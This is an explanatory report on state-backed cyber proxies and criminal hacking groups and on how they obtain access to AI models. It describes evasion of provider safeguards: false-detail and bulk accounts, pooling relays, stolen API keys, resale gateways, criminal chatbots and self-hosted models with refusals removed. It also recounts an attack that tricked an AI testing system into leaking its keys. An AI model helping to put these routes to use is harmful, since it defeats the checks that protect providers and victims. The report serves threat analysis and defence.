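# Deniable State Proxies, Criminal Hacking Groups and Access to Capable AI Models

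## Who the proxies are and how states use them

A cyber proxy is a group outside the formal state whose hacking serves a state, which can then deny responsibility for it. Patriotic hackers, private contractors and criminal gangs have all acted as proxies. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) compares the practice with privateering in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when private ships fought for states that could not reach their goals alone. *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies* (Maurer, 2018) reports that more than 30 countries were pursuing offensive cyber capabilities by 2018 and relied on hackers from outside their intelligence services.

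Much of a hacker's work consists of reading documentation, writing code and composing messages in foreign languages, and artificial intelligence (AI) models now do all three well. A group short of skilled people can get some of the missing skill from a model, with or without government help.

Whether a state backs a hacking group and whether the group used AI are separate questions. In October 2026, hackers sabotaged refrigeration systems at around 700 French grocery stores, ruining food and causing at least 15 fires. The French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and published their reasons (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). It is still unclear whether AI played any part. The security firm Recorded Future, which tracks an Iranian group it considers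 a likely culprit, had not established this by December (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*).

### The groups, and the AI terms

Hacktivists are hackers who claim a political or patriotic motive. They usually carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many computers until it stops responding, and they like to advertise the results on the messaging service Telegram. Some hacktivist groups are independent. Others are fronts, which are public personas run by a state unit, often with a logo and a slogan. A front is not strictly a proxy, because its hackers work for the state, but this section covers both because an outsider who sees only the Telegram channel cannot tell them apart.

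Companies can provide cover in the same way. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) describes the US criminal complaint over the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Prosecutors said a firm called Chosun Expo sold software and freelance programming to ordinary customers while also employing Park Jin Hyok, whom they accuse of hacking for North Korea. They said a political attaché monitored the firm's staff.

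A contractor sells hacking services or tools to a state under some kind of agreement. A ransomware gang encrypts or steals a victim's data and demands payment. In the larger gangs, a core team maintains the software and the website that lists victims, while affiliates carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. This lets a state's hackers work as affiliates without joining the core team.

The AI models relevant to these groups are programs trained on large quantities of text and code that answer requests in ordinary language. Users can reach a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, only through its provider, the company that runs it and sells access. The provider can log use, refuse requests and ban people. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) anyone can download. Users can then run and modify it on their own machines, without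 a provider monitoring them. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a provider's model on the key owner's account, so someone who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps of a task with little supervision. For instance, it can run a command, read the output and choose the next command.

### Delegation, orchestration and toleration

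Much of the later writing on state proxies borrows its vocabulary from *Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018). Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defines a proxy broadly, as a group whose offensive operations a beneficiary knowingly enables, even if only by doing nothing about them. He sorts the ties between states and proxies into three kinds, according to how much control the state keeps.

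Under delegation, the state gives a group a task and controls how the group does it. Maurer's model case is the United States. According to Mannan, US Cyber Command screens the firms it hires, allows only American citizens with top secret clearances to do the delegated work, houses some contractors in the same building as their government counterparts, and punishes breaches. It needs these controls because hired agents have their own interests and may take risks their employer doesn't want.

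Under orchestration, the state finds a group that already shares its goals and gives it money, logistical support or intelligence. Maurer's example is Iran, which, according to Weber's summary, coordinated and paid students from 2012 who had previously hacked on their own. The evidence is a US indictment, the first the government unsealed against a state-sponsored proxy. One of the indicted hackers got into the controls of a small dam near New York City.

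In the third kind, which Maurer calls sanctioning, the state gives the group no support but knowingly lets it operate. His example is Russia, where a pro-Russian youth movement launched DDoS attacks on Estonia in 2007 after the Estonian government moved a Soviet-era statue. Estonians lost access to newspapers, banks and government websites. The Russian authorities knew who was responsible but left them alone. "Toleration" is a clearer term, because "sanction" can also mean to approve or to penalise, and US officials use it in both senses about the same Russian hackers.

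States move between toleration, orchestration and delegation. Weber's review traces China from toleration in the 1990s, through orchestration by way of militia units after 2003, to something close to delegation under Xi Jinping. Russia can tolerate hackers for years and then mobilise them within days, as it did against Georgia in 2008, which Maurer calls "blitz orchestration". Weber also doubts that delegation and orchestration are as distinct as the scheme requires. Delegation is supposed to be a neutral business arrangement, but requiring contractors to be citizens with security clearances selects for loyalty. He also observes that American security firms hesitate to publish reports on American or European hacking units even when no one has ordered them to hold back. His objection is persuasive, but the scheme is still useful for asking how much control a state has over a proxy, since shared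 belief can accompany any degree of control.

Maurer's categories describe the relationship between a state and its proxies. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) instead offers a ten-step spectrum for judging how much blame a government deserves for a particular attack. Healey, who then directed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, complained that analysts suffer from "attribution fixation", the belief that nobody can judge which nation was responsible until technicians have identified the attacking machines. He thought policymakers should start with the nation and hold it responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or its citizens.

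| Step | Healey's label | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but lacks the means to stop it |
| 3 | State-ignored | Knows about the attack and refuses to act |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Leaves private attackers in charge, but urges them on as policy |
| 5 | State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support |
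| 6 | State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details |
| 7 | State-ordered | Directs proxies to carry out the attack |
| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack |
| 9 | State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| 10 | State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together |

Toleration corresponds roughly to step 3, orchestration to steps 4 to 6, and delegation to steps 7 and 10. Steps 8 and 9 do not require a proxy. The European think tank interface, in a recent analysis of irresponsible state behaviour online, treats everything from step 4 upwards as "state-backed". Maurer therefore counts a Russian gang that the police merely leave alone as a proxy, but it falls outside interface's definition. The legal tests for holding a state responsible are stricter than either definition and belong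 in the discussion of attribution.

### What each side gains

Proxies give a state deniability, because investigators who trace an attack to a server, or even to a named person, still have to show that an official was involved. Proxies are also cheap and keep soldiers out of danger. According to Mannan, a government may also keep close ties with hackers to make them less likely to attack its own agencies.

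States may also use proxies because they lack skilled hackers of their own. Maurer argues that many non-state hackers were at work before governments had cyber units, and that some governments still struggle to recruit, so they use outside hackers. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, found this unconvincing as a general explanation. If military and intelligence services have the better capabilities, they must be delegating for some reason other than specialised skill. The cases below suggest that each view is right about different states. Russian military intelligence has some of the most capable hackers in the world and hardly needed teenagers for their expertise, but they could give it distance from its operations. North Korean units that rent a criminal gang's ransomware avoid having to build and maintain their own.

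Proxies also extend a state's reach. A volunteer network can launch attacks from computers in dozens of countries, and a criminal gang may already have access to thousands of company networks when an intelligence officer asks about one of them.

The state gives the group protection, money and tasking, meaning instructions on what to hit. A US indictment of March 2017 describes all three in one case. Prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing the theft of data on hundreds of millions of Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers they allegedly used, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. According to the indictment, the officers gave him targets instead of arresting him, and let him use the same access for his own spam and gift-card fraud.

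The more closely a state supervises its proxies, the more traces of supervision it leaves and the less believable its denials become. Looser control makes denial easier, but the group may then do something the state never intended. Maurer still advises states to supervise proxies more closely, so that they keep control of escalation and of where the capabilities end up.

### Hacktivist brands with a state behind them

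Unusually detailed information about two Russian groups is now public. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, one for each group she allegedly helped. Dubranova, a Ukrainian national, had been extradited to the United States earlier that year.

The first concerns Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), which prosecutors say was "founded, funded, and directed" by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Someone using a name associated with at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to choose, and that person's organisation paid for subscriptions to criminal DDoS services. CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors, and over 75,000 Telegram followers. Its hacks of drinking water systems in several US states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons. A November 2024 attack on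 a Los Angeles meat plant spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak. If these allegations are true, CARR is a case of delegation, Healey's step 7. According to Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber*, which summarises the US account, the purpose was to deter anti-Russian rhetoric in a way that nobody could trace to the GRU.

NoName057(16), the subject of the other indictment, worked differently. Its members included employees of a Moscow body, set up by presidential order in 2018, that purported to monitor internet safety for Russian youth. These employees built the server network behind the group's own DDoS program. Volunteers around the world downloaded the program, and the group's leaders picked the targets. A daily leaderboard on Telegram showed who had launched the most attacks, and the top-ranked volunteers received cryptocurrency. The Justice Department calls the group "state-sanctioned",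 meaning approved, but the state's role goes well beyond what Maurer calls sanctioning. State employees worked alongside paid civilians, and if the indictment is accurate, the group sits near the top of Healey's spectrum, at step 10.

Indictments are stronger evidence than most in this field because prosecutors expect to have to prove them, but they are still allegations. Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and the court set trials for February and April 2026. Some separate support for the CARR allegations comes from Mandiant, Google's security company, which reported in April 2024 that the GRU hacking unit known as Sandworm had links to the group's online channels. The evidence on NoName057(16) also includes the results of a European police operation that disrupted more than 100 servers in its network in July 2025. The group was claiming new attacks within days.

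CyberAv3ngers, the main Iranian example, is a front that presents itself as a band of anti-Israeli hackers. Between November 2023 and January 2024 it compromised at least 75 industrial controllers, many of them in water systems, according to Cybersecurity Help's *FBI warns of Iranian cyberattacks on PLCs*. The FBI and six other US bodies, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describe the group as affiliated with the IRGC's Cyber Electronic Command and also call it the Shahid Kaveh Group. The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information on six IRGC officials connected with the water attacks. In September 2026 it added a reward for Amir Yaryab, whom it accuses of overseeing the group's operations.

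France supported its November 2026 attribution of the refrigerator attacks with a five-page report. According to Martin, the evidence includes fragments of Farsi text, the tools used, and infrastructure also used for reconnaissance on other industrial equipment. An annex names and pictures two commanders of Shahid Kaveh, and Paris prosecutors have asked for international arrest warrants. Iran routinely denies such operations.

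Recorded Future uses its own label, GreenJuliett, for activity that probably belongs to part of Shahid Kaveh. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), the firm cautioned that it had not independently tied the GreenJuliett infrastructure to the French attacks. The link between CyberAv3ngers and the IRGC therefore rests on agreement between two governments, with a private company supporting part of it. This is good evidence of who runs the group, but the evidence for any single attack is weaker. The evidence of the group's use of AI is separate and includes accounts that OpenAI banned in 2024.

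Other Iranian fronts belong to a rival service, the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. Tenable's *Operation Epic Fury*, a company assessment, attributes three hacktivist-style personas, Homeland Justice, Karma and Handala, to a single unit of the ministry. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (March 2026)* (2026) records that Handala reportedly wiped tens of thousands of devices at a large US healthcare company in early 2026, and that the FBI took down its leak site in March. The evidence is weaker for APT Iran. Orange Cyberdefense's *APT IRAN Group* describes it as a collective that maintains a façade of independence and cooperates closely with both CyberAv3ngers and Handala. Outsiders can't easily verify cooperation between brands, because one team can run several and separate teams can quote each other.

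Brands like these may also be publicizing their operations less. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that Iranian-aligned groups had become less vocal in recent months. That could make them harder to trace, since public boasts are among the easier clues to follow.

### Contractors

The fullest view of a contractor comes from hundreds of internal documents leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese security company. They include contracts, price lists and staff chats full of complaints about pay. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to prosecutors, the company billed its government customers between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Customers ordered some of these jobs in advance. In others, i-Soon hacked first and then tried to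 sell the data to dozens of police and state security offices.

Speculative work of this kind fits awkwardly into Maurer's scheme, because the formal relationship is delegation but nobody had delegated the break-in. The evidence is as strong as can be expected, though, because an indictment agrees with documents that the company never meant to publish.

In Iran the contractor can be hard to tell from the unit that hires it. SecurityWeek's *US Posts $10 Million Bounty for Iranian Hackers* explains that US authorities first knew one group as Emennet Pasargad, and that a later advisory identified it by the name of its front company, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan. The French report treats Emennet Pasargad as another name for Shahid Shoostari, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command. It attributes to the group the defacement of the satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*'s website and an attempt to hijack advertising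 screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics. The staff probably did much the same work whether a company or the military paid them, though the distinction matters somewhat to anyone trying to place them on a scale.

### Gangs under protection

Russian ransomware gangs are the standard example of criminal hackers tolerated by a state. For most of them, no one has shown anything beyond toleration, but a few have closer ties to the state.

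Evil Corp is a Moscow gang that stole from bank accounts and later moved into ransomware. In *Evil Corp: Behind the Screens* (October 2024), the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) stated that before 2019 Russian intelligence services had tasked the gang with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. The main go-between for the gang and the state was Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official and the father-in-law of the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets. After the United States indicted and sanctioned Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy used his influence to provide senior members with security and to keep Russian authorities from pursuing them.

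So one gang was given espionage work and also had protection for its ordinary crime. The evidence is a statement by the NCA, which published little of the material behind its conclusions. Britain, the United States and Australia backed the statement with sanctions on the same day. The US Treasury had made a compatible claim in 2019, that Yakubets was working for the FSB by 2017. But close allies share intelligence, so the two statements do not count as independent findings.

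In February 2022 Conti, then among the largest ransomware gangs, declared its support for the Russian government as Russian troops entered Ukraine. Within days someone hostile to the gang published about 60,000 of its internal messages, and more followed. In one exchange, members discussed obtaining the correspondence of a person connected with Bellingcat, an investigative outlet, about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and mentioned the FSB. Elsewhere, managers hinted at friends in the security services. The members had little reason to fake a connection for foreign analysts in private messages, but they had good reason to exaggerate one to impress colleagues. The chats are evidence of contact and the occasional favour, but they do not show that the state ran Conti. The US and British governments went further in February 2023, when they said that members of Trickbot, the crime group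 from which Conti grew, were associated with Russian intelligence services. In May 2025 German police named Vitaly Kovalev as the man they believe led the whole enterprise under the alias "Stern", and said he was probably in Russia.

A similar leak in February 2025 exposed about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a successor to Conti. Its leader had been arrested in Armenia in June 2024 but was soon free. In the chats he claims that he contacted high-ranking officials, who arranged a "green corridor" for him. Nobody has confirmed this, and a gang leader has an interest in seeming untouchable. In January 2026 German and Ukrainian investigators publicly identified him as Oleg Nefedov, a Russian, and put him on international wanted lists.

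### State hackers in the ransomware trade

In the cases so far, states use criminals, but North Korean units have recently become customers of the gangs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a network that Andariel, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency, had entered in May 2024. In September, someone used the same compromised account to deploy the Play gang's ransomware. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that Andariel and Play had cooperated, but could not tell whether Andariel had acted as a Play affiliate or had sold the gang access to the network.

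Microsoft reported in March 2025 that another North Korean group, which it calls Moonstone Sleet, had begun using ransomware from Qilin, a gang that rents its software to affiliates. The group had previously deployed only its own ransomware.

Both findings are company assessments based on technical traces, and neither implies that the gangs work for Pyongyang. The gangs may not know who their customer is. The hackers have the ties to the state, and calling Play or Qilin "North Korea-linked" on this evidence would wrongly attribute those ties to the gangs.

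In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies described an Iranian group, known to security companies as Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten, that broke into organisations in the United States and then helped affiliates of three ransomware gangs lock the victims' networks for a percentage of the ransom. The group also stole data to support the Iranian government, probably using an Iranian IT company as cover. The agencies thought the state had probably not approved the ransomware business, because the hackers worried about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. The hackers also hid from their criminal partners that they were in Iran.

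In July 2025 the security company Morphisec reported the return of Pay2Key, a ransomware operation it linked to Fox Kitten. Pay2Key now offered affiliates 80 per cent of the proceeds if they attacked Iran's enemies. If Morphisec is right about the link, a private sideline may have come to serve the state.

State hackers who also commit crimes for their own profit are usually said to be moonlighting, and there is a Chinese precedent. In 2019 the security company FireEye found that a group it called APT41 spied for the state and also stole from video game companies, with the thefts concentrated late at night, Chinese time. In 2020 the US indicted several alleged members, one of whom had boasted to an associate about being protected by the Ministry of State Security.

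These cases are hard to place on either scale. Healey's step 8, which covers state forces acting out of control, comes closest, but it applies to attacks the government did not want. Neither scale has a category for a superior who knows about his employees' sideline and tolerates it as part of their pay. An investigator who traces a ransom note to a state hacker therefore still does not know whether the state wanted the attack.

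### Volunteers in wartime

Ukraine has also called on volunteers to carry out cyberattacks. In *Cyber Mercenaries and the Crisis in Ukraine*, Maurer (2018) had already treated the country as a prime example of states outsourcing cyber operations with varying degrees of control. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly invited volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel listed Russian websites to attack and had several hundred thousand subscribers within weeks.

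A minister made the call under his own name, but it is less clear who has run the operation since. Stefan Soesanto of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich argued in June 2022 that a smaller in-house team, probably including people from Ukrainian defence and intelligence, handled more demanding operations alongside the public crowd. He inferred this from open sources, and Ukrainian officials have tended to describe the IT Army as a volunteer movement.

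The IT Army of Ukraine works much like NoName057(16). Both have a central list of targets, software for volunteers to download, and participants in many countries who may never have met an official. The minister's appeal alone puts the IT Army at step 4 on Healey's spectrum, and it would be at step 6 if officials select its targets. The US indictment describes NoName057(16) as a covert project, whereas Kyiv announced its volunteers publicly and so gave up much of the deniability that defines a proxy. Many Western governments evidently think a country under invasion has a better claim to call for such help, but that is a judgement about the justice of the war and does not weaken the volunteers' tie to the state.

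## How these groups get access to AI models

A hacker in Moscow, Tehran or Beijing cannot simply sign up for Claude, because Anthropic does not serve Russia, Iran or China. Hackers elsewhere can sign up, but they risk a ban and leave a record that investigators may later read. Anyone who wants to use a closed model for hostile work therefore has to hide something, usually their location, their identity or who is paying. Hackers have several ways to do this, and criminals have turned some of them into businesses. Most of the public evidence comes from the providers, who can see accounts, payments and prompts but often cannot identify the person behind the account.

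### Accounts under false details

The cheapest way for these groups to get access is to open an ordinary account with false details, so that the provider doesn't know who the customer is. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country, hides the user's location.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy (OpenAI, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian users, also behind VPNs, who had promoted a think tank and spread pro-Russian content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). Hackers disguise themselves in much the same way as these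 propagandists. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that Russian-speaking malware developers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each one for a single session of small improvements to their program. The provider therefore has very little activity by which to judge each account.

A state can also hire people whose details are genuine. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described accounts whose behaviour matched North Korea's schemes for getting IT workers hired abroad by deception. OpenAI thought the core group might have employed some of the users as contractors to fill in job applications and operate hardware, including inside the United States. A helper in the United States has a real American internet connection and so passes a location check. OpenAI could not determine the users'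 locations or nationalities, and the link to North Korea rests on the resemblance to known schemes.

A case from the Central African Republic has a firmer state link. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who used Claude to produce scripts, posts and staff contracts for a pro-Russian radio station. Anthropic tied the user to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, which Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in late 2023. A Russian state proxy thus appears to have used an ordinary account. Anthropic began investigating only after All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, tipped it off.

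False details mainly weaken limits by country, but they also weaken bans, because a banned user can return under another identity. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recorded the return of a probably Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted before. This time its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other video models. OpenAI was seeing more groups divide their work among several models, so each provider sees only part of their activity.

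### Free trials, pooled accounts and relays

Providers limit how much each account can be used and usually charge for their stronger models. Groups get around both problems by opening accounts in bulk. Where a provider offers new customers free trials or credit, a group can keep working at the provider's expense as long as it opens accounts faster than the provider closes them. It also avoids paying by card, which would leave a trail to a bank.

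Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two hacking clusters linked to China that were trying to get bulk access to AI models. Google gives a cluster a number beginning with "UNC" when it has not matched the activity to an established group.

UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium accounts with an AI provider and cancels them immediately. The script allegedly automates the whole sign-up, but Google does not report that the attempt succeeded. UNC5673, which targets governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used public software to pool several accounts with Claude, OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini and to share the cost. Pooling spreads a group's requests across many accounts, so a provider cannot tell what the group is doing from any one account, and banning one does little to disrupt the group.

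Google described a shift from experimentation to "industrial-scale consumption", but did not say how many accounts either cluster had. Its term "PRC-nexus" could mean a state unit, a contractor or a group with looser ties. Pooling software also has innocent users, such as small firms that share a subscription, so the findings matter because of who was using it. Google's identification of those users relies on its tracking of the clusters' other activity, much of which outsiders cannot check.

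Some operators sell pooling as a service, running relays that forward customers' requests through a stock of accounts. Anthropic reports that Chinese AI companies reached Claude through relays known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba and said that Alibaba quickly shifted to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its description of their motives deserves some caution, but it can count accounts from its own records. None of these companies is a hacking group, but a hacker who bought from the same relays would be just as hard to pick out.

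One relay account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude draft a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic could read the application, but its records combined all the customers into one account. A provider can still refuse a dangerous request from such an account, but it struggles to tell whether one customer's harmless-looking requests are dangerous in combination.

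The relay's operator, however, can read everything that passes through it. According to Anthropic, some operators save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. A state-linked group that uses a relay to hide from an American company therefore exposes its work to the operator.

Anthropic says that some people have used Claude without knowing it, because DeepSeek and another Chinese firm, Moonshot, forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes likely had ties to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance camera data about a single person. A DeepSeek customer was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the forwarded requests contained working login details for a government database. If Anthropic is right, a group that pays for a Chinese company's model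 can't be sure that its requests won't be sent to an American company.

### Stolen keys

Companies often leak their API keys by accident in public code, phone apps and websites, which criminals search constantly. Anthropic argues that a stolen key gives the thief three things at once, which it calls loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell the key in an established market and can run attacks on the model while the key's owner pays for the computing power. The activity also appears as the owner's in the provider's records, which disguises the thief.

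The disguise a stolen account provides may matter more to a state-linked group than the money it saves. Unlike an invented customer, the account's owner has usually passed whatever identity checks the provider makes, pays the bills, and may have years of ordinary use on record. Investigators who trace the account will reach the victim it was stolen from. In spring 2026, a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

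Victims' bills show more clearly how much computing power thieves can take. Security professionals call the theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports on cases that Mandiant investigated. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of them, thieves broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services that the company had never used. In one case the attackers sent more than 500,000 requests to a model in under eight hours. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations had lost $1 million by the time they shut the thieves out.

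Google judged that the clusters behind these cases were after money. The best example of a state using stolen access is older. In June 2025 Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using new malware against Ukraine. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the malware used an AI model to write commands, which it then ran on the victim's computer. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, running on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The malware reached it with access tokens, which work like keys and which Google thought were "likely" stolen. The evidence that APT28 used AI is strong because the requests are in the malware itself, but the theft of the tokens is an inference.

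### The resale market

Google has begun to see some criminals specialise in breaking in and stealing keys while others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that bundle many stolen keys and resell access to the models. In one incident, Sugue reports, a gateway charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while one victim company bore almost $1 million in costs.

A separate investigation found a similar chain. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the security company Pillar Security set up decoy AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions against them between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar traced the campaign to three connected parties who between them found exposed services, tested them and sold the access.

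Underground resellers offer access to AI models at low prices. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026, as Pogorelec reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). One reseller offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), while the official price was $1.12, about twenty times as much. That discount does not prove theft, since a reseller can run an open-weight model itself, but the same seller also advertised commercial models at around ten cents per million tokens.

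Resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021 is Anthropic's label for a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers it caught misusing AI. The group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software it supplied stole their login details for Anthropic's service. GTG-50021 then sold those details to other resellers, and the customers lost access to their own accounts.

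In a related scheme, criminals set up websites that posed as discount AI services and persuaded visitors to install what looked like well-known AI software. The software kept collecting new login details even after a victim's provider noticed the theft and reset the old ones.

People who buy resold access to AI models cannot easily tell which model is answering them. A hacker who says they use Claude may be honestly mistaken, so a group's own statements about its AI model are weaker evidence than a provider's logs or a request found inside malware. Resale hides buyers from the provider but exposes them to other criminals, since the seller sees their requests and may be stealing from their machines. A careful intelligence service might well avoid resellers for that reason, though a hacktivist group with no budget probably would not.

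### An attempt on an unreleased model

GTG-50020 is Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking criminal operation that broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

GTG-50020 then used the same skills against the AI industry. Its first known target there was a vendor with an automated system for testing AI. GTG-50020 tricked the system into revealing its stored login details, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. It immediately switched its own work to those keys and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets, at the vendor's expense and under the vendor's name.

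GTG-50020 then ran a second campaign from the same servers, attacking roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with slight variations on the approach that had already worked once. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic counted more than a dozen different attempts to do so, all of which failed. The stolen keys came from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says that GTG-50020 never got into the company's own systems.

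The claim of failure comes only from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in having it believed. But Anthropic is also the only party that could know, since it controls who can use an unreleased model, and it volunteered the awkward fact that thieves had been using its customers' keys. Anthropic also says that the misuse in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case that involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models.

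Vendors are attractive targets because some of them test models or have special permission to use them. Anthropic reports that several groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. These programmes give stronger abilities only to users whose identity and purpose a provider has checked, but the checks help little if someone else has a customer's key.

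### Underground AI services

Sellers on criminal forums also advertise chatbots built for crime. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they market them much like legitimate companies do, with a free version that carries ads and paid tiers that add features. Almost every notable tool Google tracked in 2025 offered help with phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware.

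Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on established ones. For example, the sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but it ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini.

A service like Xanthorox hides its customers from the commercial provider, who sees only the seller's accounts. The customers still don't get the privacy they paid for, because the provider can read their requests. It can also cut them all off at once by closing the seller's accounts, and Google disabled the accounts it identified. The customers also have to trust the seller with their details. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels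 of about 19,000 users, according to Pogorelec.

Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering a newer kind of product, an autonomous hacking tool that comes without a model. Buyers load their own stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The seller claims that the tool found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, a figure Bitsight could not verify. If such tools sell well, the price of stolen keys will matter to people who want to run hacking tools, not just those who want to chat with a model.

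### Models that hackers run themselves

Hackers can run an open-weight model themselves, without a provider. The developer publishes the model and never learns who is using it. If they rent a server, the hosting firm has a customer record but does not normally monitor what they ask the model to do. No provider can log their requests or ban them, and they can also remove the refusals trained into the model. How many groups do this depends on what the models can do and how much they cost to run.

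According to Pogorelec, Bitsight saw mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply on the forums it studied, and thought the more skilled hackers were moving towards these models. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests. This is stronger evidence of interest than of use. Forum counts can also mislead. Ransomware mentions fell 49 per cent over the same period, which Bitsight thinks was partly because of takedowns and moves to closed channels.

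### State-linked and criminal use

The evidence for state-linked groups is concentrated in a few of these routes.

| Route | Supplier | Main control it weakens | Published evidence of state-linked use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts under false details | The provider, unknowingly | Country limits and bans | A Russian influence operation (Anthropic); accounts resembling North Korean schemes (OpenAI) |
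| Free trials and bulk sign-up | The provider, unknowingly | Payment checks and usage limits | An attempt by a China-linked cluster (Google Threat Intelligence Group) |
| Pools and relays | The group itself, or a relay operator | Monitoring of individual accounts | A China-linked cluster (Google Threat Intelligence Group); researchers at state institutions (Anthropic) |
| Stolen keys | Thieves and brokers | Identity checks and billing | Probably APT28 (Google Threat Intelligence Group) |
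| Resale of stolen access | Criminal gateways | Identity checks and bans | None in these reports |
| Underground AI services | Criminal developers, using commercial models | Monitoring of individual users | None in these reports |
| Self-hosted models | Developers who publish weights | Refusals, logging and bans | Forum discussion only, mostly criminal |

The empty cells are weak evidence that states avoid these gateways. A provider that traces a resold key can identify the company that lost it and perhaps the gateway, but not the gateway's customers, so it could not tell an intelligence officer paying $60 a month from a teenager paying the same. States probably do use the gateways somewhat less, since a state unit has the staff to run its own pool of accounts and good reason to distrust criminal middlemen, but nobody outside the gateways can measure the difference.

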